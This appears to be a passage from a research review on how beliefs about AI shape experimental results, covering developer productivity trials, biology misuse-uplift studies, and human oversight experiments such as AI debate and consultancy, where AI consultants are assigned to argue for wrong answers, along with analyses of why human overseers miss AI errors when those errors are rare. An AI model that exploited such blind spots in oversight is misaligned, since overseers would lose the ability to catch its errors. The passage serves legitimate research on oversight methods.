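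The second trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published separate estimates for the ten who had returned from the first trial and the 47 new recruits. Negative numbers mean that tasks took less time with AI:

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
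| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. Even if they were narrower, they would apply only to the people and tasks that remained in the trial. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish them if they couldn't use AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without it.

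Expectations were only one cause. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. Some developers worked on other things while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

METR argues that its estimates are probably a lower bound, because the missing developers and tasks were likely to be the ones that gain most from AI. This argument assumes that developers know where AI helps, and the first trial had shown that they could be badly wrong about its average effect. Some evidence suggests that they can at least tell which tasks it helps with more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the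 missing tasks were like these, including them would have raised the average, but not above 12 percent. If they were tasks that AI shortens from 20 hours to two, including them would have raised it much further.

Discouragement at working without AI could have pushed the estimates the other way, making AI look more useful. One developer compared doing too much work without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People who feel like that may work slowly or reluctantly without AI. The missing tasks probably had a larger effect, but METR's figures still can't be treated as a guaranteed minimum.

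### Later evidence on technical work

Asking people how much AI helps them avoids the problem of refusal but depends entirely on their beliefs. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. Looking back to March 2025, when the first trial was under way, respondents put the value of their work with AI at 1.3 times its value without AI. They were different people from those in the trial and answered a different question, so this doesn't contradict the slowdown, but it is a reason for caution.

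METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and performance. They may also have overcorrected for it, or done work in which AI was less useful. METR weakly favors the first explanation. The researchers also looked at seven people who had answered 10x or higher on at least two of the questions about value. The researchers could see public work from only two of the seven, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

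Another approach is to give everyone an AI. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make an AI training script run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

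Nobody had to work without AI in this pilot, and METR chose the task, so participants could not hold any back. That should reduce both refusal and discouragement. But people who know they have the newer model may still try harder or trust it with more of the work. And because the pilot compares two models, it does not measure how much either one helps compared with no AI.

METR has also studied AI's contribution without a trial. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on company data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Such an assessment doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but the surveys and interviews still reflect what employees believe.

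### Novices in a laboratory

Trials of whether AI could help people misuse biology usually recruit novices, who have less basis than experienced programmers for judging what AI can do. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. In that trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices worked alone on a series of laboratory tasks for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The materials were harmless, but the tasks modelled a workflow that could have dangerous uses.

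All participants received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly gave half of them access to leading models and the internet, and the other half access to the internet alone. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core workflow, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without it. A separate group of subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 percent. The high expectations of the researchers and experts didn't produce a positive result.

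The AI group did somewhat better on less demanding measures. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that far. After seeing the data, the researchers added an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, 0.74 to 2.6, included no benefit.

Expectations could matter most for partial progress. AI users were more likely to start tasks, perhaps because a model could explain where to begin. But they may also have started because having an AI made the tasks seem manageable, while people without one may have put tasks off because they knew the other group had better tools. Final success depends more on skill and correct materials, which people cannot get from confidence alone.

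Between week 2 and week 8 of the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Hong and colleagues take the AI group's change as a sign of the models' limitations. The change in the other group could have discouraged its members, since people who increasingly believe they are missing something useful have a reason to stop trying.

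Other measures suggest that discouragement was limited. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout the study. Thirteen people in the AI group and 12 in the other group left early or missed too many sessions, so lack of AI did not drive people away. Only four people without AI admitted using it for the study, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Self-reported effort is an imperfect measure, though, because the groups worked in separate rooms and people may have judged their own effort against that of others in their room.

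The first survey also came too late to show how much people expected from AI at the start, or whether those who expected most reacted most strongly to their assignment. Participants answered it in week 2, when they already knew their group and had spent several sessions in the laboratory. The training may have made the groups more equal in their ability to use AI, but it also let people try a tool that half of them then had to do without.

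### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used similar models but purely computer-based tasks, and found a large benefit. Novices answered difficult biology questions or completed programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 percent with the internet alone and more than 17 percent with AI, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each group.

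The design was weaker than Active Site's. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with a technical background to work with or without AI. Another ten people, who did the written questions, alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Most of those doing written tasks received an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. This gave them little reason to cheat, but it also meant they had little incentive to persist with a very hard question when they knew AI would be available for the next one. Low effort without AI could therefore have widened the gap in performance between the two conditions.

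Expectations are unlikely to explain most of what these trials find. On one test, novices scored 10 percent without AI and 41 percent with it, while the models alone averaged 41 percent. The models' knowledge is enough to account for that gain, and no experiment with sham AI has found an effect of belief close to that size.

The one test on which AI didn't raise scores is also evidence against a general boost from expecting AI to help. Novices scored 58 percent without AI and 53 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. On this test, unlike the others, the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper most relevant to the task. If merely having an AI made people perform much better, it should have done so here too. The evidence isn't decisive, because some models refused to help with this test and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

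Participants also rated their confidence in their answers at regular intervals. Both groups were overconfident, and the AI group was more confident at every point. When people said they were 100 percent sure, those with AI scored about 45 percent on average and those without it about 35 percent, so the AI group's extra confidence was partly justified. It could have come from the AI's help, from faith in AI or from both, because the ratings didn't measure what people expected of AI. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to ask participants about their expectations before they knew their condition.

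Language models rated the participants' written responses without information about who had used AI. Their ratings showed more signs of confidence and gratitude in the AI group, but also more frustration, so AI access did not simply put people in a better mood.

Carelessness did not seem to be the main problem either. About 83 percent of the people with AI tried to check its answers. On several tests, people with AI did worse than the models alone. On one, the best model scored 49 percent and people with AI 25 percent. People who deferred more to the models tended to do better, although the researchers didn't assign deference at random. When the AI knows much more than its user, trusting it too little can reduce the measured benefit more than trusting it too much.

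The two biology trials fit an explanation based on the models' abilities better than one based on morale. The models helped a lot when they could supply the answer, and much less when people had to carry out a delicate procedure by hand. Encouragement should have helped in both settings, perhaps more over eight weeks in a laboratory. But the trials differed in many other ways, including their participants and how they measured success.

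### Should a misuse estimate include encouragement?

An AI might make a novice more likely to attempt something dangerous, or to keep going after a failure. Some of that encouragement comes from the model's replies, such as suggestions about what to try next. This is part of what the system does, so it belongs in any estimate of the system's effect. It is harder to decide whether to count encouragement that comes from just knowing that a powerful AI is available.

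One view is that the effect of belief should count as part of AI's uplift. People who believe AI is helping them may persist longer, and persistence could make a real attacker more dangerous even if the model's advice were no better than a textbook's. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) supports a similarly broad view, arguing that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing only whether it raises their success rate. On this view, a trial that removed the effect of belief would underestimate the risk.

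The opposite answer is that the estimate should measure what a particular model adds. If people's confidence comes from AI's general reputation, they will have it whichever model they use, and withholding a developer's latest model won't take it away. The effect may also differ between volunteers and real attackers. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that the people they can recruit for studies have different motives and incentives from the people they want to learn about. A student paid by the hour may need much more encouragement than a committed attacker, who may need none.

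Greater confidence doesn't always increase risk, either. In the computer-based study, the researchers suggest that plausible but wrong answers might hinder a malicious user more than a refusal would, because the user would confidently pursue an approach that doesn't work. An estimate that counted any increase in confidence as added risk would report a higher risk in such a case when the actual risk was lower.

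Whether an estimate should include the encouragement people get from having AI depends on the decision it informs. Someone forecasting how many people might succeed with AI should include that encouragement. Someone deciding whether to release a new model should estimate what it adds to the models people already have. Neither estimate should include discouragement in the control group, because a real attacker without AI would not be disappointed at having just watched other volunteers receive it.

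## How do overseers' beliefs about an AI affect oversight experiments?

Overseers who expect an AI to make mistakes may reject more of its answers, right or wrong, and so catch more mistakes without getting better at recognising them. In many oversight experiments the AI is wrong far more often than a useful assistant would be, so participants have more reason for suspicion than most people who check an AI's work. Few researchers have varied what overseers hear about the AI, and the evidence on how much it matters is mostly indirect.

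Oversight experiments test whether people can judge an AI's answers when they don't know enough to check them alone. Participants get help, such as a debate between two AIs, a critique of the answer or evidence collected by another model. Researchers then compare the participants' judgments with the correct answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the debate method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. One of their worries was belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by what they already believe rather than by its logic.

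Overseers also have beliefs about the AI itself, such as how often it is wrong and whether it might be lying. Researchers influence these beliefs through their instructions, any feedback they give and the share of faulty answers they include. All of these are part of the treatment, just as the description of the system is in a trial of AI assistance.

### Better judgment or more suspicion?

A warning that an AI makes mistakes might lead overseers to read more closely and get better at telling faulty answers from sound ones. Or it might just lead them to reject more answers of both kinds. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these effects. It starts from the hit rate, which here is the share of faulty answers that the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate, the share of sound answers that the overseer flags. Then:

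d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The quantity d′ ("d prime") measures how well an overseer tells faulty answers from sound ones, and is 0 if they flag both equally often. The quantity c measures how reluctant the overseer is to flag anything. It is positive for trusting overseers and negative for suspicious ones.

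Here is an invented example of an overseer before and after a warning:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers flagged | 60% | 76% |
| Sound answers flagged | 10% | 20% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| Reluctance to flag (c) | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy if half the answers are faulty | 75% | 78% |
| Accuracy if a tenth are faulty | 87% | 80% |

The warning raises detection by 16 percentage points but hardly changes discrimination between faulty and correct answers. It improves accuracy if half the answers are faulty and reduces it if a tenth are. If 100 out of 1,000 answers are faulty, for example, this overseer catches 16 more of them but also raises 90 more false alarms. The extra suspicion may still be worthwhile when a missed error would be very harmful.

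The formulas assume that evidence of a fault follows a bell curve of the same width for sound and faulty answers, which real judgments may not fit exactly. Using them also requires data on how overseers treated sound answers, but many researchers report only overall accuracy or the share of errors caught.

### What the judges knew in two debate experiments

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had human judges answer questions about science fiction stories they had not read. In a debate, two people who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge questioned a single person, who argued for the right answer half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies.

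These judges knew the debate setup very well. The same 19 people, including six of the researchers, served as both debaters and judges. The researchers explained how the questions were created and revealed the correct answer after every session. They did this to test how well debate works among skilled participants. An overseer who has never argued for a false answer and never learns which of their judgments were wrong might do worse.

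A judge who distrusts both debaters equally has no reason to prefer either answer, but in a consultancy, where only one answer is defended, a suspicious judge can pick the other. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87 percent of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74 percent if it argued for the right one. Counting rejection of a wrong answer as a hit, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.8 and bias (c) is −0.24, which means judges leaned toward suspicion. They leaned toward trust with human consultants, since they accepted 40 percent of those consultants' wrong answers.

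Michael and colleagues suggest that judges caught GPT-4's lies because it lied badly, but stayed somewhat doubtful when it was honest because there was no lie to catch. This explanation fits the results, but GPT-4 was the consultant in only 76 sessions, so the gap between 87 and 74 percent could be due to chance.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories with AI debaters and paid judges. The judges' accuracy was 88 percent with debate, 78 percent with consultancy and 60 percent with no help. They saw correct answers only during training, on easier questions. The software marked which quotations came from the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

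The researchers also considered what judges might infer about the error rate. If every judge had met equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, a judge who had agreed with the first several would have had reason to reject the next. So they drew the consultant's side at random each time, although this left some judges with more dishonest consultants than others.

The main problem in these consultancies was judges failing to draw out evidence, rather than trusting the consultant too much. Khan and colleagues read through the wrong judgments and found that in 74 percent of them, the judge had failed to get the consultant to reveal the passage that would have settled the question. In 14 percent, the judge had gone along with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence. In a debate, an opponent can supply the missing passage, whatever the judge believes about AI.

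In both experiments the consultant was wrong about half the time. This makes the comparison with debate fair, but a judge who knows the error rate has no reason to defer to the consultant. An assistant that is right 95 percent of the time deserves some deference, and people may accept its occasional false claims much more readily.

### Judges who already have a view

More recent debate experiments recruited people with opinions about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 Americans judged claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. Half held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy.

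Debate may have contributed less to that difference than it appears. All 68 people did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Those 51 had also gained practice from the consultancies. Judges' accuracy before each session was similar under both methods, but that only measures what they already knew, not how well they could weigh an argument.

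The consultancy sessions say more about trust, because the published figures are detailed enough to work out hits and false alarms:

| Judges' views | Wrong consultants rejected | Right consultants rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 29% | 14% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Sceptical | 47% | 18% | 0.83 | 0.49 |

Both groups tended to accept what the AI told them, and the mainstream group did so more. If we treat sessions as independent, the difference in c is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in d′ could easily be. Each judge did several sessions, so even the difference in c is less certain than this suggests. Perhaps people who trust scientific authorities also tend to trust an AI that cites sources. But Rahman and colleagues selected judges for their views on COVID-19, not on AI, and the groups may have differed in many other ways.

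Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Each person judged only one session, so practice in earlier sessions could not affect the results. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with consultancy.

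The debate group started ten points lower, doing worse than a coin flip, so regression to the mean may account for some of its improvement. Its final score was only nine points above the consultancy group's. The published percentages suggest that about 90 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. If so, chance could explain the nine-point gap.

These four experiments provide some evidence that debate helps, particularly when debaters can show evidence that the judge lacks. But none of them compared judges who had heard different things about the AI's honesty or reliability, so they don't show how much the results of consultancy would change if judges expected the consultant to be nearly always right.

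### Checking facts with help from an AI

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind studied naturally occurring errors. They asked online workers to check sentences that Gemini, Google's language model, had written in answer to users. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, and workers without help judged 75.1 percent correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it judged 60.5 percent correctly and the workers did better.

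The researchers then showed separate groups of workers different parts of the AI's output. They warned all of these workers in several places that the information could be misleading, and told those who saw the AI's verdict that it might be wrong. On the 280 difficult sentences, people without help scored 69.3 percent. Those who saw only search results and quotations from web pages scored 73.3 percent, the only clear improvement.

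This group did better than unaided workers when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3 percent against 71.3) and about the same when it was wrong (64.0 against 61.5). If disagreeing with a wrong verdict counts as a hit and disagreeing with a right one as a false alarm, d′ rises from about 0.85 to 1.18. The quotations therefore improved people's discrimination and didn't just make them more or less trusting.

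Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 84 to 86 percent of the time when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. The warnings did not stop them from following it. Another group saw the verdict with the AI's confidence, which was never above 62 percent on these sentences. This group also did worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong. Because every assisted group read the warnings, the experiment can't show whether people would have followed the AI even more without them.

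By contrast, in the earlier experiment on spotting liars in game-show transcripts, people's accuracy recovered once they learned how poor the AI was. A plain statement of an AI's record may be easier to act on than a general caution or a confidence score for each item, but the two tasks are too different to be sure.

The best kind of help also changed with practice. In a later round, workers from the same pool were more accurate without help, reaching 82.7 percent across all sentences. The quotations no longer made a clear difference on difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence now reduced accuracy. A method that Jain and colleagues would have recommended for newcomers could be useless or harmful for experienced workers.

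In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people across eight sets of safety-related tasks. With the kinds of AI help the researchers tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

If an AI is usually right, help can make a person more accurate overall even as they catch fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 answers right, and help leads a person to accept 85 of those instead of 75 but to catch four of the ten errors instead of six. The person is now right 89 times instead of 81, but misses more of the errors that oversight is supposed to catch. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor summary of an oversight experiment.

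### Doctors and faulty advice

Automation bias is the habit of adopting automated advice without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's advice did not eliminate the effect.

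Other studies measure how often doctors adopt an AI's mistakes, and the rate depends heavily on what the researchers divide by. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those a pathologist's accuracy suffered because they adopted the wrong prediction. Those 12 are 0.2 percent of all observations but 10 percent of the observations where the AI was wrong, which are the only ones where a pathologist could adopt an error.

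*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an automation bias rate of 7 percent. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw the AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of an important threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, which account for the 7 percent. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

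The 0.2 and 7 percent figures depend partly on how often each AI was wrong, so they don't measure how readily doctors follow bad advice in general. If either AI had been wrong twice as often, its figure might have doubled even if doctors responded to errors in the same way. To compare the studies, readers would need to know how often doctors gave in to wrong advice and how often they resisted correct advice.

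### When errors are rare

An AI's error rate also affects how willing people should be to flag its answers. For an overseer who simply wants to be right as often as possible, the best level of reluctance is:

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Here p is the share of answers that are faulty and ln is the natural logarithm. The overseer in the invented example has a d′ of 1.53. If half the answers are faulty, the best c is 0 and the overseer catches 78 percent of the faults. If a tenth are faulty, the best c is about 1.4 and the overseer catches only 25 percent. If one answer in a hundred is faulty, the overseer catches about 1 percent and accepts almost everything.

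This happens without any laziness or loss of skill. The calculation assumes that a missed error is no worse than a false alarm, and an overseer who thinks missed errors are worse should flag more. But it shows how much detection can depend on what people believe about the error rate, even if the answers are the same.

People may also pay less attention when they rarely find anything, which would lower d′. People searching images for a target, as baggage screeners do, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. There is little direct evidence on whether an AI's error rate has the same effect on people checking its text. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a framework for designers, states that users who expect frequent errors "brace for AI's mistakes", but this is a premise of the framework, not an experimental result.

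People may not notice that an AI is often wrong. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites work by Huegli and colleagues in which an object detector's mistakes reduced people's performance but not their trust in the detector. If this pattern is common, frequent errors won't make overseers vigilant unless someone tells them about the errors or gives them feedback.

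### Can people who expect errors stand in for ordinary overseers?

The detection rate in an experiment with many planted errors is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work. The consultants in the debate experiments were wrong about half the time, while the lung pathology AI was wrong about 2 percent of the time. Participants who know there are errors to find will look harder and object sooner than someone who has approved the last 200 answers. Other differences could make detection better in ordinary work, since professional overseers may know more than paid volunteers and care more about the outcome.

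Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents are likely to make mistakes unlike those of humans, which reviewers may struggle to recognise. It adds that training on human feedback pushes an AI toward work that looks correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are the ones people tend to miss. The paper does not measure these effects. But researchers can only plant errors they know to be errors, so their samples leave out any that nobody has learned to recognise.

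Comparisons between oversight methods should generalize better than detection rates to overseers with different expectations. If everyone in an experiment has the same expectations, a method that produces a higher d′ has helped people tell flawed answers from sound ones, and it may also help less suspicious overseers do so. The main doubt is whether expectations change how much a method helps. A critique that points out a possible flaw might add little for someone already looking for flaws but a great deal for someone who has stopped looking. In that case, an experiment with alert participants would underestimate how much critiques help less suspicious overseers, and could even rank the methods in the wrong order for them. Testing this would require giving different groups the same answers but different information about the error rate.

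Suspicion is realistic in some jobs. Someone whose job is to look for deception in a new model should expect to find some, and Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case, in which the expert is openly adversarial. An employer could also make routine checking more like the experiments by regularly planting known faults in the work and telling staff that it does so. Detection rates from experiments would then better predict how well staff find faults, at least of the kinds the employer knows how to plant.

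## How can an experiment separate what the AI does from what people believe about it?

Researchers can separate an AI's effects from those of people's beliefs about it fairly well when the AI works in the background, because they can vary what people get independently of what they are told. But nobody can hide a chat assistant from its user or fake one convincingly for long, so researchers can only keep beliefs roughly constant while they change the model, or keep the model constant while they change its description.

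### A worked example

Suppose people get these average scores on a test, depending on whether they have a working AI and whether they believe an AI is helping them. The numbers are invented.

| | Believe no AI is helping | Believe an AI is helping |
|---|---|---|
| No working AI | 50 | 53 |
| Working AI | 60 | 68 |

These are the four means written earlier as Y(0,0), Y(0,1), Y(1,0) and Y(1,1). An open-label trial finds a difference of 68 − 50 = 18 points. That difference has three parts:

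- The system adds 60 − 50 = 10 points.
- Belief adds 53 − 50 = 3 points.
- The interaction adds 68 − 60 − 53 + 50 = 5 points. People gain these only if they have a working AI and know it.

An experiment with only two groups recovers one part or a mixture:

| Experiment | Comparison | Result | What the result includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-label trial | 68 − 50 | 18 | System, belief and interaction |
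| Placebo-controlled study (working AI or sham) | 68 − 53 | 15 | System and interaction |
| Working AI, announced or unannounced | 68 − 60 | 8 | Belief and interaction |
| Unannounced AI or no AI | 60 − 50 | 10 | System |
| Placebo study (sham or no AI) | 53 − 50 | 3 | Belief |

A placebo-controlled study would therefore measure a 15-point benefit from the AI, although the AI adds only 10 points for people who don't know about it. Researchers need all four groups to isolate the interaction.

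Even when a study includes all four conditions, its published figures may look different, because the usual analysis averages each effect over both levels of the other factor. Here it would give 12.5 points for the system (the average of 10 and 15) and 5.5 for belief (the average of 3 and 8). These also add up to 18, because averaging splits the interaction equally between the two effects.

### A sham AI as the control

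A sham system keeps belief the same in both groups while only one group gets the working system. *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used a sham to test software that spots growths in the bowel. An observer watched the software's output on a second monitor, out of the endoscopist's sight, and reported the alerts. Neither the endoscopist nor the patient knew whether the system was real.

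Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 34 percent of the 484 patients examined with the real system and 28 percent of the 478 examined with the sham. Earlier trials without blinding had also found a benefit, but endoscopists in those trials could have searched more carefully because they knew the software was on. That could explain the benefit in this trial only if the quality of the alerts revealed which system was in use. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.03 to 1.79.

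The masking required an extra person at every examination, and the endoscopist got the alerts second-hand, which is not how doctors would normally use the software.

Developers of medical apps have more experience with shams than AI researchers do. *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham* (Bos, Preller and colleagues, 2023) describes the ideal sham as a copy of the product with the same design, the same length of treatment and every component except the active one. In *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder*, all but one participant believed that the sham app was a real treatment, and participants' depression and quality of life did not change significantly.

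These shams work because users can't check what the system is doing. Users can check a chat assistant, so the nearest substitute for a sham one is a weaker model. It is an AI and replies fluently, but it also gives real help.

### The balanced placebo design

A balanced placebo design varies what people receive separately from what they are told they are receiving, which fills all four cells of the table. It comes from research on alcohol. In the early 1970s, most specialists believed that alcohol set off a physical reaction that made alcoholics lose control of their drinking. The psychologist William Miller (1995) recounts in *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics* how Marlatt, Demming and Reid tested this idea in 1973.

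Researchers asked alcoholics and social drinkers to compare three drinks and rate them with words such as "sweet" and "strong". The ratings were a cover story for measuring how much people drank. The researchers told half the participants that the drinks contained alcohol and the other half that they didn't, and gave alcohol to half the people in each of these two groups. How much people drank depended on whether they believed they were drinking alcohol, rather than on whether they were. The effect of belief was larger among the alcoholics.

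In dozens of later studies, people's belief that they had drunk alcohol affected social behaviour such as aggression, while impaired movement and memory depended mostly on the alcohol itself. Researchers later used the design with caffeine, nicotine and other drugs in healthy volunteers, but Miller, Wendler and Swartzman knew of no trial with patients when they wrote *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (2005).

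The design's main weakness is that participants may not believe the instructions. In *The effects of acute alcohol intoxication*, Colloff and Flowe (2016) gave 100 women either vodka and tonic or plain tonic. They rubbed vodka on the rims of all the cups and added limes soaked in vodka. Everyone who was told the truth believed it, as did 73 percent of those who drank tonic but were told it was vodka and tonic. Only 31 percent of those who drank vodka but were told it was tonic believed what they were told. Placebo drinks failed to convince many participants in *Effects of acute alcohol consumption on emotion recognition in social alcohol drinkers* too, where only 45 percent of the placebo group thought their drink contained alcohol.

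Disbelief on this scale can badly distort the estimates. Suppose Colloff and Flowe's percentages applied to the invented AI experiment, and that people who saw through a false description scored the same as people who had been told the truth. The sham group would average 52.2 instead of 53, and the group with an unannounced AI would average 65.5 instead of 60. The total effect would still be 18 points, but the researchers would attribute 15.5 to the system, 2.2 to belief and only 0.3 to the interaction, when the real interaction is 5.

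An AI experiment will probably have the most trouble with the same cell, because an unannounced AI that helps a lot is easy to notice. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* (Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel, 2011) adds that sceptical participants may wonder why they are being told what they have received. Researchers therefore need a cover story for the announcement as well as for the treatment.

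Some researchers leave out the difficult group, in which people receive the treatment without knowing it. *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments* describes an experiment that did so for ethical reasons, so no group drank alcohol unknowingly. The paper argues that the remaining groups are enough to separate physical from psychological effects. In the invented example, those groups would score 50, 53 and 68. These scores are enough to measure the 3 points from belief, but not to divide the other 15 between the system and its interaction with belief. The argument therefore holds only if there is no interaction.

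Enck and colleagues also describe hidden treatment, which doesn't require deceiving patients. Patients know that they will get a drug but not when, and researchers compare their condition before and after it starts. Researchers could similarly switch a background AI on and off at random, with the user's agreement. The user's beliefs would be the same throughout, so any difference would come from the system. This works only if the AI's effects start and stop quickly, because a user who learned something while it was on would keep the benefit after it was turned off.

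### Masking the source of text or advice

When the AI's contribution is a finished text, researchers can withhold who wrote it. Every reader then has the same information about the source, so differences in their responses should come from the text. This masking is easy and requires no deception, but it fails if readers can guess the source. In the debate experiment described earlier, about three quarters of the people who faced GPT-4 recognised it as an AI.

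Researchers can make an AI harder to recognise by limiting its speed and length, but this may remove part of what they want to measure. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI and shortened its messages, it lost its advantage over debaters who had extra coaching. That result applies to an AI that has to write like a person, and most AI systems don't have that restriction.

Passing an AI off as a human is a stronger form of masking, but it has larger drawbacks. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a study of 601 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot presented as a person. The researchers expected that many people would not be fooled, so they recruited about 200 people for that group and about 100 for each of the others. From the larger group, they then analysed only those who had believed the chatbot was a person.

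Keeping only the people who mistake the chatbot for a person nearly doubles the cost of the group and undermines the random assignment. Those people may be more trusting or less used to chatbots, and the researchers did not filter the other groups in the same way. The study of COVID-19 conspiracy theories had a similar problem because it excluded doubters only from the group with the human label. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and report the effect of the *description*, even though that understates the effect of believing it.

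### Swapping models behind one interface

Researchers can also give people different models under the same name and introduction. *Safety and User Experience* reports a double-blind trial of Woebot, a chatbot that guides people through self-help exercises. For two weeks, 81 people used a version with generative AI and 79 used a version that followed fixed rules. Both versions had the same character and self-help programme, so the comparison isolates what generative AI adds.

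The comparison can't show whether Woebot helps people at all, since the rule-based version also offers self-help based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Any comparison with a weaker model has the same limitation. If people with an older model average 62 in the invented example, the new model's advantage is 68 − 62 = 6 points. A researcher who reported this as the effect of having an AI would miss most of the benefit.

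People's beliefs may still diverge once they see the replies, but as in persuasion evaluations, that counts as part of the model's effect. However, researchers need to remove clues unrelated to the quality of the help, such as a model naming itself or its developer.

### Giving one model different descriptions

The reverse approach keeps the system the same and changes only what people are told about it. Kosch and colleagues cite an experiment by Spiel and others in which Tetris adjusted the speed of its falling pieces to suit the player. The adjustment was on for everyone, but the researchers told only one group about it. The pieces fell at different speeds in the two groups, which suggests that knowing about the system changed how people played. In the invented example, this comparison gives 68 − 60 = 8 points, which combines the effect of belief with the interaction.

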